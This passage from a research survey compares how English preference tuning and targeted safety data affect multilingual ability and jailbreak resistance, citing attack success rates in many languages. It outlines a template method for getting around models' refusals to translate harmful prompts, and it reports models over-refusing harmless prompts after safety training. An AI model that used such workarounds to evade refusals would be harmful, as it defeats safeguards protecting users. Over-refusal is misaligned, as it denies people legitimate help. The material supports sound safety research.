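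| Starling | Mistral | Overlaps with Tülu's | PPO on Nectar | Better in most languages | 0.8% worse |
| Zephyr | Mistral | 99.9% English | DPO on UltraFeedback | Significantly worse in six of nine | 9.7% worse |
| Llama 2 Chat | Llama 2 | Undisclosed | PPO on undisclosed data | Worse in most languages | 12.7% worse |

The gain in the Tülu 2 row is surprising, because token F1 for the same model fell from 51.2 at the base stage to 44.5 after DPO. Ryan and colleagues instead scored answers with a classifier trained to judge whether two answers are equivalent. The scoring method may not explain the whole difference, because the classifier still takes word overlap into account and the two studies also used different prompts and numerical precision. But a drop that becomes a gain in another set-up is poor evidence that the model lost ability.

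These comparisons combine SFT with preference tuning. Tülu 2 and Zephyr help separate the two stages. Both went through DPO on UltraFeedback, so the preference data can't explain why Tülu 2 improved and Zephyr got worse. The difference between their base models, Llama 2 and Mistral, probably doesn't explain it either, since Starling also started from Mistral and improved. SFT is therefore the most likely cause. Zephyr's SFT model was already worse than its base in most languages, and Ryan and colleagues attribute the other models' gains largely to SFT. They could not separate the stages for Llama 2 Chat because Meta never released its SFT version.

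Ryan and colleagues also ran two language detectors over each message in the Tülu SFT data. The developers meant to train an English assistant, but the data included 141,970 non-English messages from ShareGPT, 16,801 from FLAN v2 (a collection of academic language tasks) and 11,441 from Open Assistant (conversations written by volunteers). Only 71 messages were in Bengali, and the data for Zephyr contained none. Ryan and colleagues conclude that this accidental multilingual training explains both the general gains and the decline in Bengali. The explanation is plausible, but they compared released models and didn't train any without the non-English messages.

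One result from the Tülu 2 paper doesn't fit the explanation well. Ivison and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ShareGPT alone, the source of more than 80% of those non-English messages. It scored 24.0 on TyDiQA, less than half the pretrained base's score. A model trained on an earlier Tülu mixture, which had more FLAN data, scored 52.9. Unlike ShareGPT, FLAN has many tasks with brief answers. Training on brief answers seems to have mattered more for token F1 than training in other languages.

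Results on a second benchmark, Belebele, support the same conclusion. It has 900 multiple-choice questions per language about short passages. Ryan and colleagues compared the probabilities that each model gave to the letters A to D, so the models did not have to write anything. No model, including Zephyr, became significantly worse in any of the nine languages. Zephyr could apparently still understand passages in the languages where its written answers had become worse. However, tuning may also have made the models better at multiple-choice questions, which could hide a small loss of understanding.

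Format can lower a score even when a test is entirely in English. In a test of guessing a secret word from a conversation, a chat version of Alibaba's Qwen did worse than its base model because it began by explaining each guess and reached the ten-token limit. When Ryan and colleagues raised the limit to 100 and used the model's own chat format, its results were much closer to those of the other chat models, most of which had improved.

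### Answers in the wrong language

A model can also give the right answer in the wrong language. In *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-Improving* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 rated Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 100 requests at 9.60 out of 10 in English, 2.21 in Russian and 0.76 in Japanese. But the model's translations of its own English answers scored 7.75 in Russian and 7.89 in Japanese. It could write respectable Japanese but often didn't when asked a question in Japanese. GPT-4o rated the original Japanese answers higher, at 2.97, so the size of the gap depends partly on the judge.

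Yang and colleagues used this gap to build preference pairs without asking anyone to rate answers. The model answered each prompt in English and in another language, then translated each answer into the other language. The answer originally written in English became the chosen one. GPT-4 agreed with this labelling in 57% to 79% of the pairs it checked, depending on the language. If the model had replied to a Russian prompt in English, that reply became the rejected answer, so the pairs directly trained the model to reply in the language of the prompt.

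In one study, researchers ran two rounds of DPO, with an added SFT term, on 1,000 everyday prompts in English, Spanish, Russian, German and French. Because the training was multilingual, it cannot show what English preference pairs alone would do. The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 7.8% to 19.3% in Russian and from 8.7% to 16.0% in German, while its average scores on four multilingual tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by less than one point. Preference tuning can therefore greatly change the quality of answers in a language with little change in measured knowledge, and there is no obvious reason this would happen only when answers improve.

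None of the training prompts were in Chinese, yet Chinese answers also improved. In direct comparisons, the first-round model's wins over the starting model exceeded its losses by 32.2 percentage points, and the second-round model's wins over the first-round model exceeded its losses by 22.4. The Chinese score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, rose from 5.64 to 6.22 out of 10. Wrong-language answers also became less common in Japanese, which was also missing from the training data. The tendency to reply in the user's language can therefore transfer to other languages, and this may account for part of the Chinese gain, though the win rates don't show how much.

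A separate experiment with maths prompts measured accuracy and wrong-language answers side by side. On MGSM, the starting model gave 33.6% of its Chinese answers and 28.0% of its Japanese ones in the wrong language. Training, which again covered only the five languages, had these effects:

| Language | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong language before | Wrong language after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
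| Spanish | 45.6% | 64.0% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Russian | 48.8% | 62.0% | 7.6% | 0.4% |
| German | 46.8% | 57.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| French | 46.4% | 60.8% | 1.6% | 0% |

The change of language can't have produced these gains, because Spanish accuracy rose most and almost all the Spanish answers were in Spanish from the start. MGSM scoring checks only the number, so a correct solution written in English gets full marks, whereas TyDiQA may give it none. A switch to English could therefore sharply lower the TyDiQA score without affecting the MGSM score.

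Sometimes the ability is missing. When Yang and colleagues repeated the method with pairs in Thai, Bengali and Swahili, the win rate rose from 2.8% to 28.1% in Thai, but only from 1.1% to 4.5% in Bengali and from 1.0% to 2.1% in Swahili. The training data were the model's own translations, so the model must already have had much of its Thai ability. When Google Translate did the translating instead, Swahili still reached only 3.5%. Yang and colleagues note that training at this stage cannot make up for a language that was scarce in pretraining.

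### Comparison with reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Three studies offer better-controlled evidence on training languages, but all use reinforcement learning on checkable answers, so their results serve only as a comparison with preference tuning. They mainly use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), in which the model writes several answers to each question and training favours those that score above the group's average.

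Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond English-Centric Training*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on maths problems in one language at a time. Average accuracy on MGSM across ten languages rose from 31.8% to 62.7% with English training and to 71.5% with German training. German training produced higher scores than English training in all ten languages, including English (91.0% against 85.8%). With another 3-billion-parameter model, German training again produced the higher average, though English training was slightly better for English.

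The German-trained model had stopped answering in German. On a harder set of maths problems, it answered every German question in English or a mixture of languages. The English-trained model answered German questions in German 96% of the time. When Huang and colleagues instructed and rewarded the German-trained model to keep to the language of the question, its average accuracy fell from 61.4% to 52.0%, below the English-trained model's 55.7%. They suspect that the freedom to switch languages is one reason for the German-trained model's higher accuracy, which would not help a user who needs an explanation in German.

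*GRPO Beyond English*, a much larger study, found a smaller difference between training in German and training in English. It trained nine models with 1 to 8 billion parameters by rewarding correct answers to generated puzzles. For most other languages, German training beat English training by only 1 or 2 points. English training raised the average score in every language tested, by 25.9 points in English and 17.3 in Swahili, while training in Swahili raised the Swahili score by 32.2.

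Some other drops in the study look more like real losses of ability, because neither output language nor format readily explains them. After training on the puzzles, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat model lost an average of 15.7 points on harder maths in its training language and 20.7 in the others, while its scores on easy maths hardly changed. These models were rewarded for reasoning in English whatever the training language, and the maths tests check only the final answer. Training on English prompts largely avoided the drops. The study ran each setting once and used no penalty for drift, and either choice could exaggerate the drops.

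Raj, Maan and colleagues (2026) separate the causes of lower language scores most clearly, in *Indic-Task Gains and Regressions after Reinforcement Learning*. They took a 30-billion-parameter model that had undergone SFT in English and eight Indian languages, then used reinforcement learning to train it on maths, multiple-choice questions, structured data and office tasks. No reward depended on the language of the answer. On XQuAD, a test much like TyDiQA, F1 rose by 11.7 points in English and fell by 19.3 points in the Indian languages.

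The share of those Indian-language answers written in English had risen from 8.7% to 91.7%. When Raj and colleagues graded the answers again with a method that tolerates surrounding prose, the score moved by at most 0.24 points, so longer answers did not explain the lower score. The model had not lost its general command of the languages either, since its score for translation involving Indian languages rose by 21.8 points on a 100-point scale. Raj and colleagues did not translate the English answers back and grade them, which would have shown how many were right.

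One possible cause is that, early in training, answers in Latin script received more reward on average than answers to the same prompts in Indian scripts. Nearly all of the difference came from the structured-data and office tasks, where a correct output may be a number or the name of a software function. The graders were not meant to favour English, but the model could still learn that answering in English brought more reward.

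These studies suggest that a skill learned in English can transfer to many other languages, though English is not always the best source and low-resource languages benefit from training of their own. They also suggest that a model can stop replying in the user's language if nothing in training rewards it for doing so. English-only preference tuning doesn't reward this, because the right answer to an English prompt is nearly always in English. But both answers in each preference pair are in English, so DPO doesn't directly train the model to favor English over Bengali. Any shift toward English would be a side effect, unlike the shift in the Indian-language study, and the reinforcement learning results can't show how large it would be.

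### Measurements that would separate the causes

When a language score falls, a researcher could distinguish the three explanations by saving the answers from before and after tuning and checking them in several ways. The table shows the results to expect from each explanation if it is the only one that applies.

| Measurement | Lost ability | Wrong output language | Changed format |
|---|---|---|---|
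| Share of answers in the language of the question | Steady | Falls | Steady |
| Precision and recall, reported separately | Both fall | Both fall | Mainly precision falls |
| Score after translating stray answers into the language of the question | Stays low | Recovers | Stays low |
| Rating by a judge who accepts any correct answer, in any wording or language | Falls | Steady | Steady |
| Multiple-choice accuracy, from the probabilities of the options | Falls | Steady | Steady |
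| The same test in English | Often steady | Steady | Falls |

The judge would have to be a fluent speaker or a model with proven accuracy in that language, because automatic judges can be unreliable in Swahili and Telugu. Language detectors also struggle with very short answers, and some answers belong to no particular language. In *Multilingual Open QA on the MIA Shared Task* (2025), the researchers examined 15 correct Telugu answers, and 7 were just numbers. Names and numbers therefore need to be counted separately, because a model can get them right without writing any Telugu.

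The Tülu 2 models are public, so this test would need no new training. The 70-billion-parameter pair is the best place to start, because the score fell most at that size. Researchers could ask both models to reply in the language of the question with as few words as possible. If the 17.8-point gap nearly closed, the preference-tuned model would still have the ability that TyDiQA is meant to measure.

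## How much targeted data do safety and languages need?

If English preference tuning leaves a model with weak Swahili or less resistance to jailbreaks, a developer can add data aimed at the problem, but researchers disagree about how much is needed. Some think a little is enough, because the model already has most of the ability and a few examples will complete the transfer. That would imply a few hundred examples in total. Others think transfer is too patchy to rely on, so each language and each type of harm needs its own examples, which would imply thousands in each of dozens of languages.

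The experiments on this question use data collected to teach languages or safety, so they are only a comparison with general instruction data.

### Forty examples in other languages

The case for adding only a little targeted data began with SFT experiments. In *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google model pretrained on hundreds of languages, on 4,640 everyday instructions with answers. Replacing about 40 of the English examples with translations into 11 other languages, fewer than four per language, made the model much better at following instructions in those languages.

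They repeated the test with only five languages besides English, and the model also improved in six languages absent from the tuning data, including Czech and Hebrew. In another test they spread a fixed number of examples over more languages. With three or four languages, the model did almost as well in an unseen language, on average, as a model tuned entirely in that language. Adding more languages brought no clear further benefit.

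These models replied in the language of the instruction even after tuning in a single language, which other models may not do. Shaham and colleagues attribute this ability to PaLM 2's multilingual pretraining. The experiments also included no preference tuning and no safety tests. Forty examples may be enough to show a model that it should answer Finnish instructions as it answers English ones, but to refuse harmful requests in Finnish, the model must also recognize them.

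### Six languages and a 15% safety mixture

Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, tested safety and helpfulness together in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic. They paid native speakers to write about 900 harmful prompts per language. A Cohere model generated variations of 100 of these prompts in each language, two Cohere models answered the variations, and GPT-4 chose the better answer. This produced 5,457 safety pairs, which the researchers mixed with 30,000 general pairs based on UltraFeedback prompts, so safety made up 15% of the data.

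They tuned an 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 model in three ways. The table shows how often each version gave harmful answers to a sample of prompts, and how often GPT-4 preferred that version's answers over the starting model's on ordinary requests.

| Model | Harmful, according to GPT-4 | Harmful, according to people | Win rate on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.8% | 56.7% | |
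| SFT on the preferred answers | 11.2% | 25.6% | 67.4% |
| DPO alone | 22.3% | 38.3% | 48% |
| SFT, then DPO | 14.4% | 30.5% | 71% |

Aakanksha and colleagues conclude that a model can become safer and more helpful at once, and the last row supports this. But the safety gain came from SFT. DPO then slightly raised the share of harmful answers, as judged by both GPT-4 and human raters, even though 15% of the pairs were about safety. Tülu 3 also became much safer during SFT and then lost some of that safety during DPO.

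The human raters found about twice as much harm as GPT-4 did, but both ranked the four models in the same order. The comparison between methods is therefore more reliable than the percentages.

The benefit also varied by language, even with similar amounts of safety data. After SFT and DPO, harmful answers fell by 79% in Arabic and 72% in Hindi but only 32% in French, where answers to prompts about culturally specific harms got worse.

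### Matching the English safety gap

Safety pairs in low-resource languages are usually machine translations, so a model trained on them with DPO learns from the translation errors as well as the content. *MPO* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes multilingual reward gap optimization, which relies less on the translated text. It uses the model's own behaviour in its safest language, usually English, as the standard for the others.

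The method starts from a measure of how strongly a model prefers a safe answer $y_w$ to an unsafe answer $y_l$. For language $t$, this reward gap is

$$RG^t=\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. Dividing by length matters because unsafe answers tend to be longer than refusals. The chat version of Llama-3.1-8B had an average gap of 1.58 in English and 0.04 in Bengali on the same 100 pairs. Since $e^{1.58}\approx4.9$, a typical token of the safe English answer was about five times as likely as a typical token of the unsafe one. In Bengali the two were almost equally likely. Attacks succeeded 9% of the time in English and 55% in Bengali.

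For each pair, a frozen copy of the model computes the gap in the dominant language, $RG^d$. The model in training computes the gap for the same pair in the target language, and the loss is the squared difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_1=\mathbb{E}\big[(\beta\,RG^t-RG^d)^2\big]$$

Here $\beta$ scales the target-language gap, whereas in DPO it sets the strength of a drift penalty. A second term, $\mathcal{L}_2=\mathbb{E}\big[\|h^d-h^d_{\text{ref}}\|^2\big]$, keeps the model's hidden state at the end of each English prompt ($h^d$) close to its original value ($h^d_{\text{ref}}$). Training minimises the sum of the two terms.

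If $\beta$ is 1 and a Bengali pair has the average values above, the difference is $0.04-1.58=-1.54$, so training makes the safe answer more likely relative to the unsafe one. This effect weakens as the Bengali gap grows, disappears when the gap reaches 1.58, and reverses beyond that. DPO's effect also weakens as the gap grows, but it never disappears or reverses.

Zhao and colleagues trained on 100 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of answers labelled for safety, in English and in translations into six other languages. The table shows the share of MultiJail attacks that succeeded, counting irrelevant replies as successes so that a model could not appear safe by answering with nonsense.

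| Model | Language | Before | DPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 14.6% | 6.4% | 2.2% |
| | Bengali | 49.5% | 22.9% | 12.4% |
| | Swahili | 37.8% | 37.1% | 10.8% |
| | Average of six languages | 31.9% | 14.7% | 6.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | English | 2.5% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| | Bengali | 20.3% | 23.8% | 16.5% |
| | Swahili | 14.6% | 13.3% | 7.9% |
| | Average of six languages | 11.0% | 10.6% | 6.8% |

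With the same pairs, DPO did almost nothing for Llama's Swahili, while MPO removed more than two-thirds of the successful attacks.

General ability barely changed. Llama's average score in the target languages fell by 0.7 points on a multilingual version of MMLU and rose by 4.5 on MGSM. Its English score on the MT-Bench conversation test went from 7.31 to 7.25 out of 10. Removing the term that preserves English made attacks succeed slightly less often, but lowered the average MT-Bench score across languages from 5.25 to 4.86. The main results do not include over-refusal.

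MPO extends safety to other languages from one in which the model is already safe, so it can't make a model safe if it never learned to refuse. When Zhao and colleagues used the Bengali gap as the standard instead of the English one, the average attack success rate rose to 58.2%, compared with 31.9% without MPO.

A hundred pairs per language is very little data, which favours the view that small additions are enough, but every target language had its own hundred. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested languages with no safety data of their own. They ran DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with safety data in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. The attack success rate on MultiJail fell from 22.2% to 15.6% in Bengali. Among the languages without training data, it fell from 14.0% to 8.9% in Italian and from 13.3% to 10.5% in Korean,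 rose from 19.7% to 23.2% in Javanese, and stayed at 94.9% in Swahili. If irrelevant replies counted as successes here too, the Swahili figure may partly reflect the model's poor Swahili.

### Templates in 44 languages

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) ran a much larger experiment in *How I Aligned Your Model*, training on most of the languages they tested. They started with 2,500 harmful English prompts and reserved 500 for testing.

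One method gets around models' refusals to translate harmful text by having a model replace the words that make a prompt harmful with labelled gaps, such as one for an illegal substance. The remaining template is harmless, so a model will translate it. The model then fills the gaps in the target language with harmful terms, harmless terms, or people, groups and events from the local culture. Other models check the results. A single prompt can yield up to 15 harmful versions per language, as well as harmless versions with nearly the same wording.

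Neuwinger and colleagues used SFT to train several models on refusals, helpful answers to the harmless versions, and general instruction data. They then ran DPO on pairs of answers written by the SFT model. Each table cell gives three percentages, for the original chat model, the model after SFT, and the model after DPO. The first two columns cover prompts in up to 60 languages, built from HarmBench requests that were not in the training data. OR-Bench is a separate test of over-refusal, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

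| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless versions refused | OR-Bench refusals | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3, 3.0, 1.4 | 10.3, 13.4, 6.3 | 82.6, 27.4, 34.6 | 63.3, 50.3, 51.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3, 3.0, 1.3 | 23.2, 13.5, 6.0 | 83.2, 45.6, 38.4 | 80.2, 72.8, 72.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5, 4.3, 2.9 | 2.7, 28.4, 19.8 | 52.5, 26.4, 49.8 | 83.0, 75.6, 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9, 1.7, 2.0 | 4.5, 14.1, 5.3 | 4.6, 35.7, 24.8 | 84.0, 67.9, 68.5 |

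All four models became safer, but the effect on over-refusal varied. Both Apertus models, from a Swiss research programme, refused fewer harmless prompts than before on both tests. Olmo's refusal rate on the harmless versions rose from 2.7% to 19.8%. Llama ended close to its original rate on those prompts but refused five times as many on OR-Bench as before.

Some of these refusals may be justified. Native or fluent speakers with safety expertise agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels in a sample of the templates, compared with 91% of the "harmful" labels. A judge model also rated about 20% of the OR-Bench prompts as harmful.

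DPO reduced refusals of the harmless versions in every model, and attack success stayed low. In the six-language study, by contrast, DPO slightly increased harmful answers. The template pairs came from the model's own answers, and the training data matched harmful prompts with near-identical harmless ones, which may have taught the models to distinguish the two. The studies differ in too many other ways to be sure that this explains the different results.

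Models also improved nearly as much in languages outside the 44 as in the training languages. The Swahili result from the four-language study seems to conflict with this, possibly because Swahili has no close relative among English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, whereas a language left out of a set of 44 may still have relatives in it. Training data that covers many languages may therefore not need to include every one, but data that covers only a handful leaves some users unprotected.

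Models also differ in the extra data they need. Olmo 3.1 32B answered none of the original English HarmBench prompts but 13.7% of the translated versions. Llama 3.3 70B answered 13.0% in English and 5.3% in translation, so more data in other languages would not address its largest safety gap, which is in English.

### When the model writes the language poorly

Safety data can do little for a model that doesn't know the language. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, studied Hausa, a major West African language, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They machine-translated 10,000 safety examples and had people correct 3,000 of them. They then trained the model with SFT, followed by DPO, on either the corrected examples or the full set.

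A Gemini model judged the answers to 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. It also rated the quality of the answers from 0 (all poor) to 1 (all high).

| Model | Harmful prompts "refused" | Harmless prompts refused | Quality of replies to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 100% | 9.6% | 0.02 |
| SFT, 3,000 examples | 100% | 40.5% | 0.24 |
| SFT and DPO, 3,000 examples | 100% | 11.0% | 0.02 |
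| SFT, 10,000 examples | 100% | 24.5% | 0.35 |
| SFT and DPO, 10,000 examples | 100% | 11.0% | 0.04 |

The refusal rate is perfect throughout, but for the untuned model it is almost no evidence of safety. When asked in Hausa how to steal candles from a shop, that model produced a garbled description of the shop, which passed because the judge counted any reply without harmful content as safe. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that refusal rates alone are unreliable where a model writes the language badly.

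They also conclude that SFT teaches a model to refuse fluently, while DPO teaches it when to refuse. The evidence for the claim about DPO is weak. After DPO, false refusals and fluency both returned almost exactly to the untuned model's levels, and the two models' published replies to the candle question are garbled in much the same way. A simpler explanation is that DPO undid what SFT had taught. The results are similar enough to suggest a technical fault, such as the SFT changes not carrying over to the DPO runs.

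SFT itself benefited from more data. Adding 7,000 uncorrected translations to the 3,000 corrected ones reduced false refusals from 40.5% to 24.5% and improved fluency. The model needed far more than 40 examples here, probably because it had to learn Hausa as well as refusal.

European languages are an easier case, but small models struggle with some of them too. Krasnodębska and colleagues concluded from RefusEU that smaller models can need balanced multilingual data. The 8-billion-parameter model's writing quality supports this, though its safety scores do not, since training on English pairs alone did slightly better. In the six lower-resource languages, including Slovenian and Latvian, the model's grammar held up better after balanced training than after English-only training. For those languages, it did better still when another model translated the request into English and the answer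 back.

Balanced data improved safety more clearly in the 70-billion-parameter model. Harmful answers averaged 0.5%, about a tenth of the rate after English-only training, and the Slovenian rate was 1.5%, compared with nearly 20%. The balanced set was 12 times as large as the English-only set, but size alone doesn't explain the difference. Training on six high-resource languages, with six times as many pairs as English alone, still left the Slovenian rate at 11.1%.

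### From one type of harm to another

Developers also need to know whether training on one type of harm protects against others. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) fine-tuned pretrained models on prompts about cybercrime and tested them on prompts about violence and physical harm. The safety score is the share of answers that an automatic OpenAI moderation tool did not flag.

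They report that learning to refuse cybercrime requests did not transfer to violence, because SFT on cybercrime data raised the violence score only to about 40%. But several of their runs barely made the models safer on cybercrime itself, so there was little improvement to transfer. The table gives three of their results from training on cybercrime preferences. KTO is a method related to DPO that learns from single answers labelled good or bad.

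| Model and method | Cybercrime, before and after | Violence, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | 38.4%, 43.9% | 32.9%, 39.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B, DPO | 35.9%, 55.2% | 48.2%, 58.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B, KTO | 35.9%, 74.5% | 48.2%, 76.5% |

When training improved the cybercrime score, much of the improvement also appeared in the violence score. With KTO, the cybercrime score rose by 39 points and the violence score by 28. These runs suggest that the improvement partly transfers from cybercrime to violence.

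The most effective remedy was pseudo-labelling, in which a larger model wrote new answers to the violence prompts. These became the chosen answers, and the original answers became the rejected ones. On Llama, every method except PPO then scored above 95% on violence and above 99% on cybercrime, even though the new pairs covered only violence. These scores do not account for over-refusal.

Pseudo-labelling also failed in one case when combined with DPO. SFT on the new answers raised OLMo's violence score to 95.6%, but DPO on the same data then lowered it to 63.1%. KTO and ORPO kept the score above 95%.

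Karouzos and colleagues measured the loss of diversity only for summarisation, where they adapted models from Reddit posts to news articles. They sampled 16 summaries of each text and measured how much their meanings differed. The diversity score was 0.46 after SFT on Reddit data and 0.24 after DPO on Reddit preferences. With pseudo-labelled news data, it fell to 0.07–0.08 for DPO, KTO and ORPO, but only to 0.22 for PPO and 0.25 for GRPO. About 10% of summaries from the model trained on pseudo-labelled data followed one template, opening with "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of those written by people. Repetitive wording matters less in a refusal than in a summary, but this repetition could spread to ordinary answers.

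A less demanding remedy was to mix ordinary news examples into SFT, without any preferences about them, which reduced the difference between Llama's win rates on Reddit posts and news articles from 23.5 points to 4.3. Pseudo-labelling also needed little data, as a tenth of the new news data worked about as well as all of it. The data's relevance mattered more than its quantity. DPO with pseudo-labelled news data won 78.5% of comparisons on news, while DPO with equally polished Reddit data won 62.9%.

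Safety training on culturally specific harms may be especially useful. Aakanksha and colleagues had prompt writers mark each harm as global (recognised anywhere) or local (dependent on a culture or its history). For example, a question about why an indigenous Filipino group should be denied education is local. Their model gave harmful answers to 12.2% of global prompts after safety training on global harms, and to 8.0% after training on local ones. For local prompts, the rates were 10.7% and 7.6%. Local examples worked better for both types, though GPT-4 judged the answers and may miss harm that depends on cultural knowledge.

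The template study gives another reason to include local detail. Prompts with local names and prompts with generic terms got past the models about equally often, but often for different requests. Of the requests that succeeded in at least one version, only 40–45% succeeded in both. A developer who trains and tests only on translations would miss many failures that occur with local details.

### What targeted data costs

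The loss of general ability seems to depend more on the kind of training than on the number of languages. In the template study, heavy SFT lowered GSM8K scores by 7 to 16 points, and the later DPO recovered little of that. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect the cause was the quality of the general data in the mix. DPO on RefusEU's balanced data changed scores on a multilingual MMLU by less than one point in nearly every language, and MPO's effects were similarly small. GSM8K tests school maths and MMLU tests general knowledge, so these figures are only roughly comparable. In the six-language study, the tuned models won more comparisons on open-ended requests but translated worse than the starting model.

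Machine translation takes little effort, but correcting it takes skilled work. It often softens harmful language, so editors of the Hausa examples had to restore the harmful intent as well as fix the grammar, adjust the formality and replace Western details. MPO reduces the need for this correction. It gave the best results with three translation models of different quality, while the results of rival methods varied considerably.

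Qin and colleagues need only translated questions, not written answers. They use two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. The teacher receives a harmful question in both English and another language, such as Javanese, with an instruction to reason in English and reply in Javanese. The student receives only the Javanese question, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher must therefore be able to write a usable reply in the language.

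Licences also limit the choice of data. Aakanksha and colleagues needed special permission from Cohere, where most of them worked, to train on answers from one of its models. The developers of the Japanese *LLM-jp-4* models, which are post-trained with only SFT and then DPO, follow a stricter policy (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026). They rule out data made with OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, Claude or Llama, even if the dataset has a permissive licence. That would exclude UltraFeedback, because GPT-4 rated its answers, and the safety pairs from the six-language study, because GPT-4 chose between the answers. A team with such a policy has to rebuild much of its targeted data with openly licensed models.
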